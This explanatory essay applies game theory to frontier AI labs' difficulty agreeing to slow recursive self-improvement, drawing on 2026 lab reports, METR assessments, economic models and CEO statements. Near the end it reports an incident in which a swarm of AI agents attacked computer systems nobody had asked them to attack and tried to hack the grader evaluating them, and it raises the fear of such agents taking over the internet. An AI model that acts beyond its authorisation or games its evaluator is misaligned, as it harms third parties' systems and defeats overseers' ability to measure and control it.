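# Collective action on recursive self-improvement: why frontier AI labs struggle to agree on restraint, and which labs must join

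## What would the labs be restraining?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and train their successors, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea further in the 2000s and 2010s, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. It remained a thought experiment for decades, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, published accounts of how much those models already speed up the companies' own research.

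People use the term RSI for different degrees of automation. At the lowest degree, AI helps researchers by writing code or running experiments, while a person decides what the code is for and whether the results are meaningful. At a higher degree, AI does most research tasks, including proposing and running experiments, while people set the direction and judge the results. In full RSI, a system designs and trains its successor without human help.

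Some apparent disagreements come from mixing up these degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reserves the term for full RSI and adds, "We are not there yet". Five months later the blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, placed the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI, counting any AI that accelerates the training of future AI. Both can be right because they define RSI differently. Full RSI is still a forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All the degrees involve automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, and an agreement would limit this activity.

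Few companies develop AI models at the highest level. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its own models. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. A frontier lab is a developer whose best model is at or very near the highest capability in the world. A trailing lab is some months behind, but close enough to reach the frontier if the leaders slowed down.

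### The evidence that it has begun

Clark and Marina Favaro wrote the June essay for the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company that studies AI's effects on society, using internal company data. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

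Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because a model can easily produce many of them, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. That estimate may also be too high, because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, although newer ones speed them up materially.

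Tests of research work are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

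In a second experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

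The models look weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, so there was room to improve on the human's choice. It showed various models the work up to each point and asked for a next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the tested model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

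All of this came from a company describing its own product. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check in November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

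The measure behind this is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions, fully autonomously, to the most important parts of model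 training, so the doubling, if it is real, happened well short of full RSI.

Anthropic has a threshold for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than more computing power or other inputs. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

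A day earlier, the company had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

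The evidence comes from more than one lab. OpenAI has published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written an essay on the same theme. The software developer Willison (2026) noted both pieces.

### What the sceptics doubt

Sceptics question both the motive for the June essay and its substance. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the essay appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote on Bluesky of a "hype train" that the big AI companies were all boarding. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that a rising share of AI-written code makes the technology helpful,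 but that this is not "a great leap".

Anthropic had tried to answer the objection about substance in advance. It argues that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, come years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Models now do that kind of work well. So even if no model ever acquires good research judgement, people can steer far more work than before by choosing the directions and leaving the rest to models. This is a good argument that research can accelerate without machine judgement, but a much weaker one that full RSI is near, and Anthropic concedes that today's methods may never produce the missing judgement.

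METR's estimate supports the reply because it measures how fast the models improve and doesn't rely on lines of code. METR also took no payment from Anthropic. However, its next study, published two weeks later, gave the sceptics some support too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is unclear how much of the progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work without them. Still, a lab could double its pace on the checkable part alone, which is enough to make restraint worth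 discussing.

### A natural target and an awkward one

Automated AI research attracts proposals for restraint because its effects can compound. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out what doubling the rate of progress would require. Capability grows with training compute multiplied by how much algorithms get out of that compute, so the growth rates of the two factors add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Using AI in research does not by itself supply more chips, so compute would still contribute one unit, and algorithms would have to contribute three to reach a total of four. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple for overall progress to double. The multiple changes if the original contributions are unequal, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.

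Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) makes algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, two to three times as much progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

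Better models add research labour, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. If the labour grows faster than the difficulty, each generation of models arrives sooner than the last. Amdahl's law, from computer science, also applies: the parts of a job that nobody has sped up limit the overall pace. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic already faces a version of this limit, because its people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion. If each generation does speed up the next, a limit on automated research slows every later generation,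 while hospitals and schools can still use existing models.

Recursive self-improvement is hard to separate from ordinary software work. It happens inside a company, on computers that also serve customers, and with much the same models that customers use. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. Any software firm does this kind of maintenance, but here it also got the training of AI models moving again days sooner. An agreement that banned such help would ban much of modern programming, but allowing it would also allow a good deal of the acceleration in AI development.

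Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is also closely tied to the labs' business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as presenting RSI, or "closing the loop", as its core business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

### Pacing, pausing and waiting for the others

Restraint can mean either pacing or a pause. Pacing is deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve, without halting development. A pause is a temporary halt to some defined part of development. News coverage often confuses the two. For example, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) ran under a headline that the company was urging a global pause, although Anthropic had asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause".

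Suppose a lab now makes what used to be two years' worth of progress every twelve months. The next two years' worth would take eighteen months if the lab paused for six months and then returned to full speed, or twenty-four if it kept to the old rate throughout. To agree on a pause, labs would need to define clearly what has to stop, what triggers the pause and what ends it, whereas pacing would require an agreed measure of speed. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, for a single lab that had opened its internal data, suggests that such measures are still imprecise.

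Either form runs into a collective action problem. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a group may all want a shared benefit and still fail to produce it, because each enjoys the benefit whether or not they contribute and would rather leave the contributing to others. For AI developers, the shared benefit is time in which safety research and public institutions might catch up. But a lab that holds back loses customers and perhaps its lead. Anthropic describes the incentive to defect quietly from a pause as "enormous", since whoever continues could take the lead.

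Olson thought small groups had better prospects than large ones, partly because each member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. The frontier labs are a small group, so there is some reason for hope. But in many of Olson's cases, a few shirkers reduce the benefit only a little. A trade association, for example, can still lobby when some firms skip their dues. If most labs gave up their lead to gain time, a single capable lab that kept going could use up most of that time.

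## Why does no lab want to slow down first?

In a simple example, two labs with equally good models must each decide whether to pace or race over the coming year, without knowing what the other will do. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, each lab has a payoff for every possible outcome. A payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that lab, counting everything it cares about, including the chance of a disaster. The payoffs in this table are invented for illustration, and Lab A's comes first in each cell.

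| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B paces. A gets 3 if it paces too, but 5 if it races, because it pulls ahead and takes some of B's customers. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing, so racing is again better. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had paced.

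When both labs race, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, since a lab that switched to pacing would drop from 1 to 0. An outcome with this property is called an equilibrium. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium, because either lab could go from 3 to 5 by racing. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pace.

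### When trust would be enough

Winning may be worth less than that if the winner faces the danger the race created. In the next table, racing against a lab that paces is worth only 3, and pacing together is worth 4.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each lab wants to do whatever the other does. A lab gets 4 from pacing and 3 from racing if the other paces, but 0 from pacing and 2 from racing if the other races. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both labs prefer mutual pacing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each lab will pace if it is confident enough that the other will.

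How confident does a lab have to be? Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will pace. A's expected payoffs are:

pacing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is the chance that the rival paces. So a lab that puts this chance at 60% should still race, although both labs would rather pace. If it paces, it gains 1 over racing if its rival also paces, but loses 2 if its rival races.

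More rivals make restraint harder. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have four American rivals. Suppose one lab racing ahead is enough to undo the others' restraint, and each rival decides independently, with the same probability p of slowing down. The chance that all four slow down is then p⁴. For that chance to reach two thirds, p must be about 90%. If p is 80%, the chance is only 41%.

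Assuming that the labs decide independently is harsh, because they watch one another and react to the same events. If all four rivals were sure to move together, a two-thirds chance that they would pace would be enough again. A joint public commitment could help by making the labs more likely to move together, even if it carried no penalties. Requiring every rival to pace may also be too strict, depending on how close behind the others are and how many labs an agreement needs.

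### Which game are the labs in?

Commentators usually call the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the term in a July 2026 headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, used it that September in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But Martin describes labs that will not slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage of it, which sounds more like an assurance game. In a true prisoner's dilemma, such an assurance would not change what a lab does.

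At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis answered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), takes this exchange as its starting point.

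Such statements are weak evidence, though. In both tables, a lab that intends to race does better if its rivals pace, so it too has a reason to sound willing to pace. Anthropic has also called the incentive to defect from a pause "enormous," which fits the prisoner's dilemma better.

Whether a lab wants to slow down first depends largely on how likely and how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. The prisoner's dilemma table can be extended by assuming that any racing, by one lab or both, creates a danger that lowers each lab's expected payoff by d units beyond what the table already counts. Mutual pacing is still worth 3, but racing against a pacer is worth 5 − d, mutual racing 1 − d, and pacing alone −d. If d is more than 2, a lab does better to pace when its rival paces, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. A 5% chance of losing 40 units makes d exactly 2, so racing and pacing against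 a pacer are worth the same. Against a racer, a lab still does better to race, because it faces the danger either way. Pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only if the lab's own racing adds more than 1 unit of danger when the rival is already racing.

Labs may disagree about d. Suppose one lab puts it at 1 and another at 3. The less worried lab is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. The more worried lab would pace if the other did, but it knows the other won't, so it races too. One unworried lab is enough to cause a race that most labs would rather avoid.

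*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea into a formal model. The players are states racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work, but the logic also applies to companies. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control of the AI against it. A side that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while a side that wins after pausing has none. Racing also improves a side's chance of winning.

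The model's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable sides in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about how much capability it takes to win. Both sides race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. If the loser of a safe race gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one side is ahead, the leader can also pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

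The model's outcome depends on the cost that each side perceives, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence that people worry more than they did in 2022, but it doesn't show whether a government or a chief executive considers the cost equal to the value of winning or nine times as large. Roussel and colleagues also concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

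In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, two firms advance a technology and each chooses when to stop for good. Every advance carries some risk of ending both firms' profits forever. A firm whose rival has stopped compares the growth in its own profits with the risk of disaster. If another month of progress would raise its profits by 5% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, it keeps going, and the rival's restraint has achieved nothing. If the gain were 2% and the risk 5%, it would stop too.

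They also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. In one of their numerical examples, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever about 1.2 and stopping alone about 0.7. Stopping first then makes sense even if there is only about a 5% chance that the rival would follow, provided that the rival would see the stop at once. The two-thirds threshold from the assurance table therefore depends on that table's payoffs. A lab that believed racing was close to suicidal would need very little trust in its rivals to stop first.

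### The threat of a future race

The argument so far assumes that each lab chooses only once whether to slow down. Real labs face this choice repeatedly, which gives them a way to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab can slow down for as long as the others do, and threaten to race forever if anyone cheats.

Whether the threat works depends on three of the payoffs. T, for temptation, is what a lab gets by racing while its rival paces. R, for reward, is what each gets when both pace. P, for punishment, is what each gets when both race. It also depends on δ, the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 now if it comes in the next round and 0.81 if it comes in the round after that.

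always pacing: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

cheating now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Pacing is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating once, and the bottom is how much the cheat's payoff drops when the punishment starts. In the prisoner's dilemma table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If the payoff for cheating rises from 5 to 11 and nothing else changes, δ must be at least 8/10, or 0.8.

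Recursive self-improvement could raise the prize for racing. In most industries, a firm that cheats on an agreement gains a few months of higher sales. A lab that raced while the others held back would also get AI that is better at research, which would help it widen its lead. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, but half of the progress comes in the last three. In this model, a lab with a three-month lead would finish when its rival had made only half the progress.

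It could also lower δ, because δ includes the chance that there will be another round. A patient lab might value next year's profits at 95% of this year's. But if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the contest will be over before its rivals can respond, its δ is only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is enough when the prize is 5 but not when it is 11. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, in which they have less reason to cooperate.

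The time to respond to cheating can shrink even while everyone keeps the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that freeze their AI capabilities, with the follower six months behind, but keep adding chips. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. Two years into the pause, it would need fewer than six because it would have far more computing power. If monitoring costs stay fixed, the agreement is sustainable for almost 19 months. After that, neither side would find it worthwhile to monitor enough to deter the other. The example uses assumed payoffs for two states, so the 19 months is not a forecast for labs. But it suggests that an agreement could fail even if no one becomes greedier or less trusting after signing.

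*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful result. In its model, two profit-maximising firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. The threat of a permanent race can keep both firms at the pace of safety knowledge indefinitely if and only if both would earn more that way than by racing. This result assumes that the danger has a ceiling, which makes the threat of racing credible.

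The outcome in the model depends on how high the danger is. When it is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of what the other firm does is not. In between, both are equilibria, and firms can get stuck racing, the worse of the two. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced, which is enough to keep the race going. Faster progress in safety research and more patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

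This optimism depends on firms seeing each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when progress stays hidden until a model's release. Their theory also assumes that a firm that gets ahead earns more but can always be caught, so rivals can always punish it for cheating. If recursive self-improvement lets one lab gain an uncatchable lead, the result no longer applies in this form. But if it also makes racing more dangerous, a cheating lab would share that risk, which lowers the temptation to cheat. I don't see how theory alone can settle which effect is larger.

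### Trading safety for speed

Labs can also race by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a competition between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

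A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a team can overcome almost any gap in skill by taking less care over safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

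s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

More surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about capabilities. Suppose two teams have full enmity and μ is 2. If neither knows any team's capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that finds out it is weak reduces safety to compensate. If both know both capabilities, the chance is 42%, because the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

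There are exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own. When capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, extra teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak, reckless team.

This seems to contradict the finding that firms hold back more easily when they can see each other's progress. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can't respond to one another. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives them a reason to hurry, but they can't reward it for holding back. Both cases partly apply to today's labs, because public benchmarks show them how close their rivals are, while much of their rivals' internal work remains hidden.

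### What would make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, accept that competition can push companies into a race to the bottom on safety. But they treat the payoffs as changeable. They point out that drug companies also gain from being first but don't generally abandon safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures.

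They identify five factors that favour cooperation. Four correspond to payoffs in the assurance table, and the fifth is trust. The changes below are illustrative, and each starts from the original table, where a lab needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate.

| Factor | Change to the assurance table | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: more confidence that others will cooperate | None, but the lab's estimate of p rises | 67% |
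| Shared upside: more to gain from cooperating | Both pace: 4 becomes 6 | 40% |
| Low exposure: less to lose by cooperating alone | Pace alone: 0 becomes 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage: less to gain by exploiting others | Race against a pacer: 3 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside: more to lose if nobody cooperates | Both race: 2 becomes 1 | 50% |

An agreement doesn't have to rely on trust alone. The less a lab would lose by slowing down alone, the less certain it needs to be that its rivals will slow down too. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They also question whether being first is always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. This is harder to argue if the leader's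 AI is doing the research, which is why the more recent models matter.

### Races in which AI does the research

Gan models a race among three labs that includes automated research. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and better models make that research faster. Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

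Each lab has a hurdle, the reduction in danger that it demands before it will accept one more month of delay. For a lab in a race, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, reflecting their impatience for profits, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three labs together, their order would not change, and each month of delay would have to reduce the danger by only 0.25%.

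The racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that best serves the labs' own interests stretches the takeoff to 69 months and cuts that chance to 6%. If the rule can add no more than a year, the chance is still 47%. Adding labs makes the race fiercer, as it usually does in *Racing to the Precipice*. The hurdle rises from 5.0% for two labs to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

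The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing this hard, but it does show that impatience and indifference to other people's risk would not explain such a race by themselves. Without the contest for the market, the labs would take 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the starting chance is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the extra danger instead of 65%, by Gan's averaged measure.

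Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its research findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so in the model they all slow to the pace a common rule would set, without any agreement. This shows how much of the race is about being ahead of the others. It is hardly a practical plan, though, because real publication is late and incomplete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

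### Pressure from investors

Anthropic and OpenAI could lose investors' confidence by slowing down first. In September 2026, both were preparing to list on the stock market at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A company about to sell shares has to persuade buyers that it will keep growing, which is harder when its chief executive is asking to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that safety concerns would delay the company's listing. The delay removes one deadline, but OpenAI still has to compete for capital and customers.

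The rest of the economy also has a stake. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth depended on the same shares. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. A slowdown could therefore hurt many people who have never bought anything from an AI lab, and they would complain to politicians.

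In mid-September, AI shares fell after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. They wanted labs to slow down together, so the fall suggests that investors expect even a shared slowdown to cost money. That would lower the payoff in the tables for mutual pacing as well as for pacing alone. One week's prices are weak evidence, especially since researchers were also warning publicly that week that AI could kill everyone. A shared slowdown also need not cost as much as a lone one. Gan points out that labs can use the computing power they take out of research to serve customers, and no lab loses its place to a rival.

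## What have the labs promised so far, and does any of it bind them?

Between June and December 2026, the leaders of several frontier labs promised, proposed or endorsed some form of restraint. In an assurance game, a lab should restrain itself only if it is confident enough that its rivals will too, so these statements matter if they give rivals good reason to be more confident. That depends on what each leader promised, under what conditions, who can check whether the promise is kept, and what the lab would lose by breaking it.

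### Cheap talk, costly signals and binding commitments

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can enforce. Such statements can still be useful when neither side gains from lying, as when two friends lose each other in a railway station and one texts to say where they are standing. But a lab might gain from lying, because even a lab that secretly intends to race does better if its rival holds back. Sincere and insincere labs therefore both want their rivals to believe they will hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). If both kinds of lab would make the same announcement, a rival learns nothing from hearing it.

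People in experiments are more trusting than this. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues had pairs of people play a game much like the assurance game. Without communication, the pairs almost never reached the outcome that was better for both. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could. So it may help if the heads of several labs speak up together, although the players were risking far less than a company would.

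A costly signal is an action that leaves a lab better off only if the lab is sincere. In the assurance table, a lab that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if the other lab believes its promise to pace. A lab that intends to pace gets 4 instead of 2, because both labs then pace. If sending the signal lowers a lab's payoff by 1.5, only the sincere lab gains by sending it.

This is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, where a cheat gains 4 from being believed (5 instead of 1), while a lab that keeps its word gains 2 (3 instead of 1). Any equal burden that puts off the cheat also puts off the honest lab, so the signal has to burden cheats more. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a degree can show ability because able people find it easier to earn one. Letting in outside inspectors could work similarly. An honest lab loses some time and secrecy, but a cheating lab also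 risks getting caught.

A commitment is binding when a lab would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a lab gains 2 by racing against a rival that paces, so a penalty of more than 2 would remove the temptation. But the penalty has to apply to both labs, because if only A faced it, B would still race and A would get 0. This gives even a sincere lab a reason to ask for a law that covers its competitors before it binds itself.

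### From the June statement to the September plan

In the June essay *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic Institute said that Anthropic expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did so too. This is a forecast of its own behaviour, so Anthropic could change its mind without breaking a promise. The condition also leaves it free to carry on as long as nobody can verify what the others are doing. Still, the statement makes clear to rivals that Anthropic would need verifiable evidence of a slowdown, and that their public statements would not be enough.

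In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on capability in an essay called *An Alien Mind*. Such limits restrict what models can do, whereas pacing restricts how fast they improve. The proposal was for joint action, so OpenAI had nothing to carry out or break until other labs agreed. The essay is some evidence that a senior figure at one of Anthropic's main rivals also wanted joint restraint.

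Dario Amodei published a fuller plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI's ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

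He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

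Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in immediately, without waiting for other labs, and this was the only unconditional promise in the plan. Amodei argued that the labs must slow the pace of improvement, but he did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. He left limits on the pace to industry-wide coordination, some of which would need government help because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

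That still has some value because the evaluators can tell whether they have access, and their presence would make later promises about speed easier to believe. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had already begun working with them. How much Anthropic gives up to send this signal depends on what the evaluators can see and publish.

Axios reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call the day he made it. Its headline, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, overstated what had happened. The heads of rival companies had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, which is closer to the two-way announcements in Cooper's experiment than anything before it. But endorsing a plan for joint action doesn't commit anyone to a particular step, and outsiders couldn't check whether any research had slowed.

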